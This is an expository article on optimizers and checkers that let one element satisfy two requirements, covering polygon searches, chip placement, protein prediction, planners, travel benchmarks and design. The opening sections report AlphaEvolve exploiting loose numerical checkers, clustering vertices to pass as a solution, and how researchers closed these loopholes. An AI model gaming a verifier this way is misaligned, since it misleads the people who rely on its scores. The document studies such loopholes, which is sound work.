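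One of the problems comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To show that the answer is no, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equidistant from it. Erdős originally asked about three equidistant vertices instead of four. According to Google DeepMind's online collection of formally stated problems, Danzer answered that version with a polygon of nine vertices.

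Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025) that their first checker accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve soon put many of the vertices in almost the same place, where their distances were close enough to pass as equal.

Suppose the polygon is 1 unit across and the checker treats two distances as equal if they differ by less than 10⁻⁸. If four vertices lie within 10⁻¹⁰ of each other, their distances to any other point differ by at most 10⁻¹⁰, so the checker accepts them as equidistant from every vertex outside the cluster. The vertices in the cluster also need four equidistant vertices, which a second cluster at the other end of the polygon provides. Eight vertices in two clusters therefore pass the whole test, although the polygon looks like a line segment.

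This is a case of overlap, so a distinctness constraint would not exclude it. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻¹² would not help much either, because the search could shrink the clusters to match.

### Dividing by the shortest side

Georgiev and colleagues changed the score to penalize vertices that were too close together. They scaled each polygon to be 1 unit across, measured how far each vertex was from having four equidistant neighbours, and divided this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If both the error and the shortest side are 10⁻¹⁰, the score is 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁰, whereas a good score is close to zero.

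However, 10⁻¹⁰ is only an upper limit on the error. Suppose the two clusters lie at opposite ends of a circle's diameter, with neighbouring vertices 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The vertices in each cluster are then side by side as seen from the other cluster, so the distances between vertices in opposite clusters differ by less than 10⁻¹⁹. In the standard number format on most computers, the numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so all these distances round to 1. The calculated error is therefore 0, and dividing it by 10⁻²⁰ still gives a perfect score of 0.

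The error measure in Georgiev and colleagues' paper avoids this because it is a ratio. For each vertex, the checker sorts the distances to all the others and picks the four consecutive distances that are closest together. If these are d₁ to d₄ and their average is d, the error is the largest value of d/dᵢ or dᵢ/d. It is 1 when the four distances are equal and larger otherwise. The two clusters therefore score 1 / 10⁻²⁰ = 10²⁰, even if all the distances round to the same number.

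Taken literally, though, the ratio can rank a wrong answer above a true solution if lower scores are better. A true solution with a shortest side of 0.1 would score 1 / 0.01 = 100. A regular octagon would score about 7.9 because its sides are 0.38 long, even though none of its vertices has more than two others at the same distance. Subtracting 1 from the ratio would give every true solution a score of 0, but it would also bring back the rounding problem unless the checker rejected very short sides. The printed formula may be a simplified description of the code.

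With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others equidistant from it, as Danzer had, but none with four.

### Rejecting crowded or overlapping shapes

A checker can also reject crowded points outright. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the "happy ending" problem, which asks how many points guarantee that some k of them form a convex polygon. No three points may lie on a straight line. Without that rule, the problem would have a degenerate solution, since any number of points could lie on one line without forming a polygon.

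The search minimised the number of convex polygons with k corners, which rewarded moving points towards a line. The checker gave a score of minus infinity if two points were too close or if three formed a triangle with too small an area. For k = 8, AlphaEvolve found 64 points with no convex eight-sided polygon. Doing the same with 65 points would have improved on the best known result, but its best arrangement still contained one such polygon.

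A fixed minimum distance also rejects any genuine solution whose points are closer together than the limit. The researchers had to choose the limit themselves, since the problem requires only that no three points lie exactly on a line.

For shapes with an area, the checker can test for overlap directly. One problem asks how to place n non-overlapping squares inside a unit square to maximize their total side length. If overlap were allowed, ten squares could each fill the whole unit square, for a total of 10. Without overlap, the best known total for ten squares is 3, reached by dividing the unit square into nine equal squares and replacing one of them with two smaller squares along its diagonal. The checker gave any arrangement with intersecting squares a score of minus infinity, and AlphaEvolve matched the best known total.

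A score of minus infinity for any overlap doesn't guide the search toward less overlap, because two squares that barely intersect score the same as two that coincide. For a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues gave overlapping tiles an infinite penalty but used a graded penalty for the puzzle's other requirement, exactly one uncovered square in every row and column. That penalty grew with how far each count was from one. A program could therefore improve its coverage gradually but never gain by stacking tiles.

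### Exact arithmetic

Tao recommends exact arithmetic or *interval arithmetic* as a defence against exploits. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for every number, so it can prove that two squares don't intersect or that two distances differ, despite rounding. But it usually can't prove that two distances are equal, because overlapping intervals show only that they might be. The polygon problem depends on equal distances, so a final check would need exact arithmetic or a separate proof.

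Georgiev and colleagues used exact arithmetic for the problem of arranging points and lines so that as many points as possible lie on as many lines as possible. If duplicates were allowed, ten copies of one point on ten copies of one line would give 100 matches. They required whole-number coordinates for the points and fractions for the slopes and intercepts of the lines, so the checker could determine exactly whether a point was on a line. Whole-number coordinates also keep different points at least 1 unit apart.

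The researchers acknowledge that the restriction excludes some legitimate arrangements. Similarly, a checker for the polygon problem that accepted only fractions as coordinates would exclude even an equilateral triangle, because its height involves the square root of 3.

Inexact comparisons can cause similar problems outside geometry. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to reconstruct networks from partial copies. The early checkers compared networks by a quick fingerprint, which two different networks can share. Once it seemed realistic that the search would exploit this, Bérczi switched to exact comparisons, at least for the smaller networks.

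### Cylinders and sofas

Another problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their central axes are 2 units apart, so Georgiev and colleagues minimised the sum of

(2 − distance between the axes)²

over all pairs. This score needs no extra penalty for overlap. Two cylinders in the same place have axes 0 units apart, which adds 4 to the sum.

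The loophole here was nearly parallel cylinders. For example, if two axes start 5 units apart and lean towards each other by a trillionth of a radian, they come closest about 5 trillion units away. Tiny rounding errors in the angle then greatly change the calculated distance, so the checker required all contacts to occur inside a cube with sides of 100 units. AlphaEvolve got the sum for seven cylinders down to around 10⁻²³. This does not prove that the cylinders touch, but Georgiev and colleagues consider it close enough for established methods to produce a proof. For eight cylinders, the sum never fell below 0.003.

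The *moving sofa problem* is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor 1 unit wide. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions. If the checker had tested only those positions, the sofa could have passed through a wall while moving from one to the next. The researchers instead counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the journey.

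Under this rule, AlphaEvolve found a sofa with an area within 0.02% of the largest possible, which is about 2.2195. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, its sofa had a provable volume of 1.81, and the researchers estimated the true volume at 1.84. The strict rule left out a small part of the sofa that probably fits, but even the provable volume was larger than the researchers' estimates for two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

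In these examples, AlphaEvolve often did well once the researchers had closed the loopholes. The examples don't show how common the loopholes were, and Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" and a tendency towards trivial solutions without counting the cases. Tao writes that designing a checker that can't be exploited took non-trivial human effort.

### Scores that make crowding useless

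Some problems need little protection, because crowding makes the score worse. Bérczi gives the example of placing equal circles in a unit square so that their common radius is as large as possible. The search proposes only the centres, and the checker works out the largest radius that fits. This is the smaller of two numbers:

- the shortest distance from any centre to a side of the square
- half the shortest distance between two centres

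With four equal circles centred at (¼, ¼), (¼, ¾), (¾, ¼) and (¾, ¾) in a unit square, the distance from each centre to the nearest side and half the distance between neighbouring centres are both ¼. If two of the centres coincide, the radius of all four circles drops to 0.

The score works because it depends on the smallest gap. An average of the gaps would be less safe because it could be higher when circles coincide. Placing two centres at each of two opposite corners of the square would make the circles in each pair coincide, yet the average distance between the four centres would be 0.94, compared with 0.57 in the proper arrangement.

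### Components on a chip

Wires connect a chip's many small components, called cells, in groups. The largest test design in *GRADPlace* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has almost 1.3 million cells. The main goal of placement software is to keep the total wire length short. If that were its only goal, it would stack connected cells on top of one another, because a wire between two cells at the same point has zero length.

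*ePlace-3D* (2015) states the underlying rule as zero overlap. With so many cells, however, most modern placement programs use methods that move all the cells at once in small steps, and these need a score that changes smoothly. They therefore replace the rule with a penalty and minimise

W + λD

where W is an estimate of the wire length, D is a penalty for crowding, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Bridging the Initialization Gap* (2025) describes the two terms as opposing forces. Wire length pulls connected cells together, and the density penalty pushes cells out of overfull areas. In ePlace and later programs such as DREAMPlace, D treats the cells as electric charges that repel each other.

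A simplified example shows what the penalty can and cannot do. Two cells, each 1 unit wide, sit in a row, and a wire connects their centres. If the centres are d units apart, the wire length is d and the cells overlap by 1 − d. With the square of the overlap as the penalty, the score is

d + λ(1 − d)²

for distances between 0 and 1. The lowest score is at these distances:

| λ | Best distance between centres | Remaining overlap |
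|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Up to λ = 0.5, the two cells stay exactly on top of each other. Above that, they overlap by 1/(2λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. When the cells barely overlap, the penalty hardly changes as they move, while the wire pulls as hard as before. Connecting the cells with ten wires instead of one raises the overlap at λ = 50 from 0.01 to 0.1, so the most closely connected cells are the most likely to overlap.

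The usual solution, described in *Apollo* (2025), is to raise λ gradually during the search. Connected cells can gather while λ is low and spread out as it rises. A separate step, *legalization*, then removes the remaining overlaps and moves the cells to permitted positions. But *Macro Placement by Wire-Mask-Guided Black-Box Optimization* (2023) notes that many overlaps may persist even after legalization when a chip contains macros, blocks much larger than ordinary cells.

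The density penalty can also miss an overlap. Placement programs divide the chip into small areas called bins and compare the total area of the cells in each bin with a limit. If a bin has an area of 4 and may be filled completely, two cells of area 1 use only half the limit, even when one lies on top of the other. Smaller bins miss fewer overlaps, but legalization still has to remove the rest.

Separating the cells does not guarantee a working chip, because the wires also need room. Shen and colleagues point out that a placement with short wires and little overlap can still fail when the software tries to route the wires. Even when each cell has its own place, many wires may need to pass through the same small area, including wires that connect cells elsewhere.

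GRADPlace adds a third term to the score to reduce wire crowding. For each connection, it assigns a probability to each likely route, such as horizontal first and then vertical. It uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of wires in each bin. If a bin has room for 10 wires and the expected number is 12, the overflow is (12 − 10) / 10 = 0.2. The overflow creates a force that pushes the routes, and the cells at their ends, towards areas with free space.

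Shen and colleagues tested this on 20 chip designs and counted violations of the design rules after routing, such as wires that are too close together. On average, two existing methods, Xplace-route and DCGP, left 3.37 and 2.56 times as many violations as GRADPlace. On one design, Xplace-route left 11,809 violations and GRADPlace left 2,202, but on another GRADPlace still left 314,636.

### Protein chains

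Overlap also occurs in predictions of molecular structure. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 model predicts the shapes of protein complexes, which consist of several chains. Its developers acknowledged in 2024 that it sometimes puts atoms on top of one another. In complexes with several copies of the same protein, entire chains can overlap. Each copy may have a plausible shape, so checking one chain at a time would not reveal the problem.

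AlphaFold 3 can generate several candidate structures for the same complex and rank them. The ranking score consists mainly of the model's confidence in the structure and is at most 1.5. A candidate loses 100 points if more than 100 atoms, or more than half the atoms, in one chain clash with another chain, so any candidate without such a clash ranks above every candidate with one.

The developers found that this penalty made overlaps rarer but did not eliminate them. It affects only the choice between finished candidates, so it can't help when every candidate has overlapping chains.

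## How do planners and constraint solvers give two roles to one thing?

A planner searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal, and a constraint solver searches for values that meet a list of conditions. Their rules usually refer to objects through variables, such as "a person p1" and "a person p2". As in the formula for a cat and a dog, both variables can take the same value unless the rules forbid it.

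### One person as the whole crew

Many planners read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) set out in *PDDL* for a planning competition. An action in PDDL has parameters, whose names start with a question mark. The planner assigns an object to each parameter and can use the action if its preconditions hold for those objects.

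In a 2020 Stack Overflow thread, *I can't seem to understand actions and goal in PDDL*, a user tried an action that Gregor Behnke had suggested, which moves a ship when two people are on the bridge. In outline, it was:

```
(:action travel
  :parameters (?x ?y ?p1 ?p2)
  :precondition (and (at-region ?x) (at-bridge ?p1) (at-bridge ?p2))
  :effect (and (at-region ?y) (not (at-region ?x))))
```

The user expected the captain and the navigator to fill the two places, but the planner used the captain for both. The precondition required the person in each place to be on the bridge, so the captain's presence alone satisfied it. Behnke explained that PDDL lets two parameters have the same value, and that adding `(not (= ?p1 ?p2))` to the precondition would prevent this. According to the online reference planning.wiki, most planners support such comparisons, but few problem descriptions use them.

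The inequality guarantees only that the two people are different. If a cook were also on the bridge, the captain and the cook would satisfy the precondition. To require a captain and a navigator, the precondition must also specify each person's job.

Ghallab and colleagues' introductory example is an action that moves a briefcase from place ?m to place ?l, with an inequality requiring the two places to differ. Without the inequality, a planner could "move" the briefcase from home to home, and the effects would put it both at home and not at home. They add that a planner should reject such a move immediately instead of looking for a way to make the two places different, since no action could do that.

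Some planners never give two parameters of an action the same value, much like Wittgenstein's convention for variables, so one object can't fill two roles in an action. Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains why this can be too strict. Suppose a chess problem uses the letters A to H for both columns and rows. Moving a bishop to column A, row A is then `moveto(bishop1, A, A)`, which such a planner will never try. No piece can move to a square whose column and row share a letter, so some solvable problems become unsolvable. Giving the columns and rows different names would avoid this.

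### A course that clashes with itself

Alloy is a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyzer searches for an example that satisfies the description. Zhang, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *AlloyMax*, use it to choose a student's courses, with this rule against clashes:

```
all disj c1, c2: stu.courses | not conflict[c1, c2]
```

The keyword `disj`, short for "disjoint", requires c1 and c2 to be different courses. Without it, both could be CS101, which takes place at the same time as itself. The rule would then forbid every course that has a lecture. Each student must take at least three courses, so the analyzer would find no valid schedule.

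Leaving out the distinctness constraint makes this rule too strict, because it must hold for *all* pairs. The same omission makes a rule too weak if it requires only *some* pair, as the earlier rule about passing two courses does. That mistake is harder to notice, because the analyzer returns a schedule instead of reporting that none exists.

Adding `disj` everywhere is not the answer either. The same model defines a conflict as follows:

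```
some l1, l2: Lecture {
  l1 in c1.lectures and l2 in c2.lectures
  l1.day = l2.day and l1.time = l2.time
}
```

The model has one Lecture object for each morning and afternoon of the week. Machine learning and compilers both meet on Tuesday and Thursday mornings, so they share two Lecture objects. The analyzer can find this conflict only because l1 and l2 can be the same object. With `disj` on this line, it would never find a conflict, and the student could register for both courses.

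The model requires at least three courses with `#stu.courses > 2`, which counts the members of a set. One course can't be counted three times, so the model needs no inequalities between courses.

### Two names for one approver

In PDDL and Alloy, two variables may refer to one object. In OWL, the Web Ontology Language, two *names* may do so as well. People use OWL to describe things and their relations, and a program called a reasoner draws conclusions from the descriptions. Suppose an office records the following:

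```
FunctionalObjectProperty(:hasApprover)
ObjectPropertyAssertion(:hasApprover :report7 :A_Silva)
ObjectPropertyAssertion(:hasApprover :report7 :Ana_Silva)
```

The first line limits each report to one approver, but the other lines appear to give report 7 two. A typical database would report an error. An OWL reasoner instead derives `SameIndividual(:A_Silva :Ana_Silva)`, meaning that both names refer to the same person.

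This behaviour is intended. OWL does not make the unique name assumption, that different names refer to different things, because it is meant to combine descriptions from organisations that often use different names for the same person or place. If one office writes "A. Silva" and another "Ana Silva", the reasoner can infer that they are the same person and combine the offices' information about her. The textbook section *Equality* notes that other uses need the opposite, as when a university wants every course name to refer to a different course.

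The conclusion is wrong if the names belong to two people and somebody entered one of them by mistake. The reasoner then treats everything recorded about either person as true of both. The office can prevent this by adding `DifferentIndividuals(:A_Silva :Ana_Silva)`, which makes the three lines contradictory, so the reasoner reports an inconsistency. No such statement is needed for numbers, so if a person can have only one age, data that gives both 34 and 35 is already inconsistent.

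OWL is therefore a poor tool for checking that two people did two jobs. If a report lists Jean and Paul as reviewers, the reasoner can't infer that it had two reviewers until somebody states that Jean and Paul are different. If the rules require two reviewers and the report lists only Jean, the reasoner reports no error, because OWL treats missing information as unknown and there may be another reviewer whom nobody recorded.

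### Repeated restaurants and attractions

In travel plans, the usual fault is duplication. TravelPlanner has rules against repeating restaurants and attractions. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo repeated attractions in about 6 to 10% of plans when it had to look up its own information, but never when it received the information in advance. Even then, it repeated restaurants in 9 to 12% of plans. This may be because a traveller eats up to three times a day, so a plan has more restaurant slots to fill. The budget may also play a part, since the cheapest restaurant is probably the same from one day to the next.

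Repeats remained a leading error in *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a much stronger system that divides the work among several agents. One agent lists the constraints on the trip, including those the traveller hasn't mentioned. Another proposes a plan, and a third checks the plan against the list. For a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach, the first agent listed ten constraints, including the budget, the dates and the return to Washington, but none concerned repeats. The plan had a different restaurant for every meal anyway, but a checker that relied on this list would have accepted the same restaurant each time.

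With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS passed every rule on 44% of the trips in TravelPlanner's validation set. The two most prominent remaining errors were repeated restaurants and conflicting transport, such as flying one way and driving the other. When Choi and colleagues added explicit rules against both, these errors largely disappeared and the pass rate rose to 59%. With Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 23% to 33%. They added both rules at the same time, so the gain from the restaurant rule alone is unknown.

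Choi and colleagues call these rules unconventional, because a real traveller may be happy to return to a restaurant. An earlier paper, *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (2024), also describes the restaurant rule as less conventional and gives it to its planning agents. Some plans that TravelPlanner counts as errors may therefore be acceptable to a traveller.

Once somebody states the rule, it is easy to formalise. Choi and colleagues write it as an all-different constraint on the trip's meals. They also report that an earlier system, which combined GPT-4 with a constraint solver, passed 93.9% of trips, but only because its designers had given it the benchmark's rules in advance. PDDL has a related condition, `at-most-once`. An example on planning.wiki uses it to stop a lorry from visiting any location twice:

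```
(forall (?l - lorry ?loc - location) (at-most-once (at ?l ?loc)))
```

The lorry may stay at a location for any length of time, but it may not return after leaving. The same condition applied to restaurants would allow a traveller to have lunch and dinner at one restaurant if they stayed there between meals.

Two systems from 2026 build the rule against repeats into planning or training. HiMAP-Travel, which uses a separate planner for each day, has a shared register that rejects venues already in the plan. When Bui and colleagues removed the register, violations of the rules against repeats rose from 8% to 34%, and the overall pass rate fell from 52.8% to 43.2%. The register also enforces the budget, which probably accounts for part of that fall. The 8% rate with the register in place is puzzling, since the register should block every repeat, and elsewhere the paper gives 1.5% and 0%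 for the complete system.

The register matters most when several planners work at once. Bui and colleagues also used the same model and training data to train DeepTravel, which plans the whole trip in sequence. DeepTravel repeated venues in only 0.6% of test plans.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, relied on training alone. They first trained a small model (7 billion parameters) to imitate a stronger model's successful plans, and it then passed every rule on 19.7% of test trips. Reinforcement learning raised this to 62.8%. They built the reward from TravelPlanner's own scores, so a model could learn not to repeat restaurants even if no traveller mentioned that rule. The trained model satisfied all the commonsense rules on 87.4% of trips, so it repeated a restaurant or attraction on at most 12.6%.

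The share of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test trips on which each system passed every rule has risen steeply:

| System | Source | Passed every rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xie and colleagues | 0.6% |
| ATLAS with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Choi and colleagues | 35.0% |
| HiMAP-Travel | Bui and colleagues | 52.7% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters after reinforcement learning | Wu and colleagues | 62.8% |

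The two 2026 systems use models trained on this kind of task, so their results may not carry over to other travel problems. Wu and colleagues note that Kimi K2.5, a leading general model in early 2026, passed fewer than 15% of trips. On *WorldTravel* (2026), a newer benchmark with more tightly connected constraints, GPT-5.2 produced a workable plan for 32.7% of the text tasks, while people managed 77.9% on a sample of 30. These figures cover whole plans, so they don't show how often plans repeated a venue.

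### One stop in two zones

Suppose a warehouse robot must visit zone A and zone B within 30 seconds. Engineers often write such requirements in *signal temporal logic*, in which ◇ means "at some moment" and □ means "at every moment" in a given period. The request becomes:

◇[0,30] (in A) ∧ ◇[0,30] (in B)

This has the same structure as the formula for a cat and a dog, except that the witnesses are moments in time. The two moments can be the same, so if the zones overlap, the robot can satisfy both halves at once by entering the shared area.

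Some obvious ways to strengthen the formula still allow this:

| Formula | Meaning | Can the robot stay in the overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| ◇[0,30] A ∧ ◇[0,30] B | Visit A and visit B | Yes |
| ◇[0,30] (A ∧ ◇[0,30] B) | Visit A, and visit B then or later | Yes |
| ◇[0,10] A ∧ ◇[20,30] B | Visit A early and B late | Yes, if it waits there |
| ◇[0,30] (A ∧ ¬B) ∧ ◇[0,30] (B ∧ ¬A) | Visit A outside B, and B outside A | No |

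The formula with "then or later" does not separate the visits, because "later" includes the present moment. The formula with separate time windows guarantees that the visits happen at different times, but they can still happen in the same place. Only the last formula forces the robot to leave the overlap, and it cannot be satisfied if one zone lies entirely inside the other.

Whether a planner stops in the overlap depends on what it optimizes. Many planners for signal temporal logic calculate a *margin* for each requirement, which is positive if the requirement holds and negative if it fails. *Constrained Optimization for Falsification and Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) gives the standard rules: "at some moment" takes the highest margin over time, "at every moment" takes the lowest, and "and" takes the lowest margin among its parts.

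Suppose each zone is a circle of radius 3 metres, and the centres are 4 metres apart. The margin for being in a zone is 3 minus the distance to its centre. A robot that drives straight to the midpoint gets within 2 metres of both centres, so both margins are 1 and the score is 1. A robot that drives through both centres scores 3, so a planner that maximises the score will choose that route. But any positive score satisfies the formula, so a planner that stops at the first positive score, or looks for the shortest route, may send the robot only to the overlap.

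### A parked car

Taking the lowest margin causes a different problem when the requirements have different units. In a related paper, Sato, Waga and Hasuo, in *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, use a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The optimizer controls the throttle and brake for 30 seconds and must meet three requirements, like those for running in a new engine:

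- the engine speed never exceeds 2,400 revolutions per minute (rpm)
- the car's speed never exceeds 60
- the car reaches at least third gear at some moment

The margins are 2,400 minus the highest engine speed, 60 minus the highest speed, and the highest gear minus 3. Sato and colleagues compare three attempts:

| Attempt | Engine-speed margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
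| Parked car | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 |
| Car that reaches fourth gear | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 |
| Car that reaches second gear | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 |

The parked car, with the brake fully on and no throttle, gets the best score because it misses the gear target by only 2, while the car in fourth gear exceeds the engine-speed limit by 9 rpm. But 9 rpm is less than 0.4% of the limit, and a small change to the throttle might bring the car in fourth gear within it, whereas the parked car has not begun to do what the engineers want.

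The parked car is not an example of merging, because it drops the gear requirement instead of meeting two requirements with one element. It would fail a per-part check, and it also fails on the combined score, because −2 is negative. The problem is that the search favours attempts like the parked car over ones that are nearly right.

Adding the margins would be worse. The parked car would score 1,400 + 59.9 − 2 = 1,457.9, and the car in fourth gear would score −6. The parked car would look like a success because its total is positive.

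The lowest margin can also hide progress. Early in a search, the engine speed may be over the limit by a thousand or more. Shifting from first gear to second then doesn't change the score, because the engine-speed margin is still the lowest. Sato and colleagues call this the *scale problem*. Dividing each margin by its limit would correct the example, since the car in fourth gear would score about −0.004 and the parked car −0.67. However, somebody would have to choose a suitable scale for every requirement.

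Their remedy is to maximise the margin of one requirement and treat the others as constraints, which only have to be positive. They then compare attempts by rank instead of by the margins themselves. With engine speed as the objective, each attempt gets a rank for its engine-speed margin, for how badly it breaks each constraint, and for how many constraints it breaks. The lowest total wins:

| Attempt | Engine speed | Speed | Gear | Number of broken constraints | Total |
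|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Car that reaches fourth gear | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Car that reaches second gear | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

All three attempts tie for first place on speed, because staying far below the limit counts no more than just meeting it. The parked car's huge engine-speed margin puts it only one place ahead of the car in fourth gear. The units no longer matter, and the car in fourth gear wins overall.

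Sato and colleagues tested the method against Breach, an existing tool that uses the lowest margin. Each had 60 attempts at every problem, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt. The researchers tried each requirement in turn as the objective and reported the best and worst choices. The number of successes was:

| Engine-speed limit | Breach | Ranking, best objective | Ranking, worst objective |
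|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 rpm | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| 2,400 rpm | 18 | 55 | 28 |
| 2,300 rpm | 0 | 37 | 0 |

The ranking method helped most on the harder problems, but at 2,300 rpm it worked only with a good choice of objective. The new program also used a different implementation of the underlying evolutionary algorithm, which could have explained part of the improvement. Sato and colleagues tested the effect of the implementation separately in the 2020 paper, with ten attempts per problem. At 2,400 rpm, Breach succeeded once, Breach with the new implementation twice, and the ranking method nine times.

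## When is it right for one element to meet two requirements?

Engineers often try to make one part do several jobs. In a 1988 paper on *function sharing* in mechanical design, Karl Ulrich and Warren Seering gave the example of a car's sheet-metal body, which supports the car, keeps out the weather, smooths the flow of air and acts as the ground for the electrical system. With a separate part for each job, the car would be larger, more expensive and less reliable. This is not merging, because nobody meant the four requirements to be met by separate parts.

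Some high-performance motorcycles have no separate frame. The engine and transmission casing has to be strong anyway, so it can carry the rest of the machine, and a frame would only add weight. Programs also need parts that meet more than one requirement, and the SQL database in SpecBench failed because it lacked them.

Chakrabarti (2001), in *Sharing in Design*, prefers the term "structure sharing", because the functions stay different and share only a structure. His example is a cable that holds up a ceiling lamp and supplies its current. He distinguishes this from "multi-mode integration", in which one structure does different jobs at different times, as a sofa bed does. A sofa bed meets the requirement for "a seat and a bed" for somebody who lives alone, but not for a host who wants to sit up reading while a guest sleeps.

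Sharing one element between requirements saves material, space and assembly work, but it tends to make a product harder to adjust, diagnose and repair. Chakrabarti compares two miniature lamps that each fulfil three functions. The first uses four structures. The second uses three, because it has no metal base and its coil structure both produces light and holds the rest of the lamp. The second lamp has six of its nine possible links between structures and functions, while the first has seven of twelve, so changing one structure in the second is slightly more likely to disturb another function.

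Venkataraman, Singh and Tilak (2021), in *Structure Sharing and Multi-Mode Integration in Successful Designs*, looked for both kinds of sharing among 253 finalists for a design award. They found it in 89 designs, ruled it out in 85, and could not tell for the other 79. The figures show that sharing is common among admired products, but not that it helps a product succeed, because the study had no sample of ordinary designs for comparison.

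### Programs that combine parts on purpose

An optimizer can look for sharing deliberately. Chakrabarti's *A New Approach to Structure Sharing* describes a procedure of Ulrich's in which a program deletes a part from a design and checks whether the remaining parts can perform the deleted part's function. If they can, the program leaves the part out. Otherwise it puts the part back and tries the next one.

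Chakrabarti's program designs sensors. Its first design for a sensor that turns a force into a voltage has a component for each property that the sensor needs. This design contains three piezoelectric crystals: one turns the force into stress, one turns the stress into electric charge, and one, together with metal plates, turns the charge into a voltage. A single crystal has all the necessary properties, so the program replaces the three with one. It also applies to that crystal the conditions on the originals, such as that the crystal can't move.

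Either method could remove a backup that a design needs. A spare pump does the same job as the main pump, so Ulrich's procedure would delete it unless the list of functions included "keep pumping if the main pump fails". Chakrabarti's program combines components that appear more than once, so it could merge a crystal and its spare into one.

### The independence axiom

Nam Suh, an engineer at MIT, proposed a rule for judging when functions interfere with one another. His *independence axiom*, the first of two axioms of good design in *Introduction to Axiomatic Design* (Suh, 1996), requires that a designer be able to adjust each function without disturbing the others. Functions can still share a part. Suh's example is a drinks can, which has to meet twelve requirements, including withstanding pressure, surviving a fall, stacking and opening easily. The can has only three parts (the body, the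 lid and the tab), but designers can adjust many features of those parts, such as the thickness of the wall and the curve of the base.

A bathroom tap shows that one part can even give more independence than two. Suppose that a basin has separate hot and cold taps, with water at 60°C and 10°C, and each supplies 3 litres a minute. The mixture is 6 litres a minute at 35°C. Opening the hot tap by another 2 litres increases the flow to 8 litres, but it also raises the temperature to (5 × 60 + 3 × 10) / 8, or about 41°C. With a single mixer lever, lifting changes the flow and turning changes the temperature:

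| | Hot tap | Cold tap | Lifting the lever | Turning the lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | changes | changes | changes | stays the same |
| Temperature | changes | changes | stays the same | changes |

The two taps break the axiom and the lever satisfies it. A distinctness constraint on the parts would favour the wrong design.

Axiomatic design encourages designers to combine parts as long as the functions stay independent, but Jahanbekam and Behdad note that the literature gives no specific method for deciding how far to combine parts. The independence axiom concerns whether functions can be adjusted separately, not whether they fail together. If a mixer tap's lever snaps, the user loses control of both flow and temperature, whereas a broken hot tap leaves the cold one working.

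### Pictures that are meant to blend

When a prompt asks for "a cat and a dog", a hybrid of the two is a mistake. But some researchers build image generators to produce hybrids, for uses such as toys and film characters, and they count it as a failure when the output shows two complete objects side by side. *VMDiff* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure "coexistent generation", with examples including a violin and a pineapple that overlap without fusing. *RMLer* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "juxtaposition" and shows an owl next to a snail.

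VMDiff takes two pictures and searches for the mixture that scores best on

S = I₁ + I₂ + T₁ + T₂ − |I₁ − I₂| − |T₁ − T₂|

where I₁ and I₂ measure how closely the result resembles each picture, and T₁ and T₂ how well it fits the name of each object. The sum of two numbers minus the difference between them is twice the smaller number, so the formula simplifies to

S = 2 min(I₁, I₂) + 2 min(T₁, T₂)

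Some checkers for pictures of two separate animals also take the lower of two similarity scores. One of these is the checker that barely penalised the cat-penguin hybrid. People who want a hybrid and people who want to avoid one can therefore use the same rule, so it is a poor way to tell a hybrid from two separate animals.

RMLer trains a small network to mix the text descriptions of two objects. Its reward is S₁ + S₂ − α|S₁ − S₂|, where S₁ and S₂ measure how closely the result resembles a picture of each object and α sets the penalty for imbalance. Afterwards, the method keeps only pictures whose two scores both exceed 0.63 and differ by less than 0.05. A picture that scores 0.70 and 0.68 passes, but one that scores 0.80 and 0.70 fails because the first object dominates.

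A picture of two separate objects might also resemble both sources. To reduce this risk, Xiong and colleagues measure only the most prominent object, and Li and colleagues separate the foreground from the background before measuring. The second precaution seems weaker, since an owl and a snail can both be in the foreground.

Xiong and colleagues also had other models judge whether each picture fused its objects into "a single coherent entity", using 780 pairs made from 40 objects. VMDiff beat MIP-Adapter, a method designed to reduce confusion between objects, by 0.540 to 0.512 with one judge, but lost by 0.413 to 0.417 with another. The preference was much clearer in a study with 76 people, where VMDiff got 67% of the votes against generators that combine several concepts, and GPT-4o came second with 13%. The question put to the models may miss much of what people look for in a blend.

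Whether a model draws one hybrid or two separate objects can depend on a small change to the method. VMDiff averages the numerical descriptions of its two source pictures in the final stage. When Xiong and colleagues joined the descriptions end to end instead, the model tended to draw separate objects.

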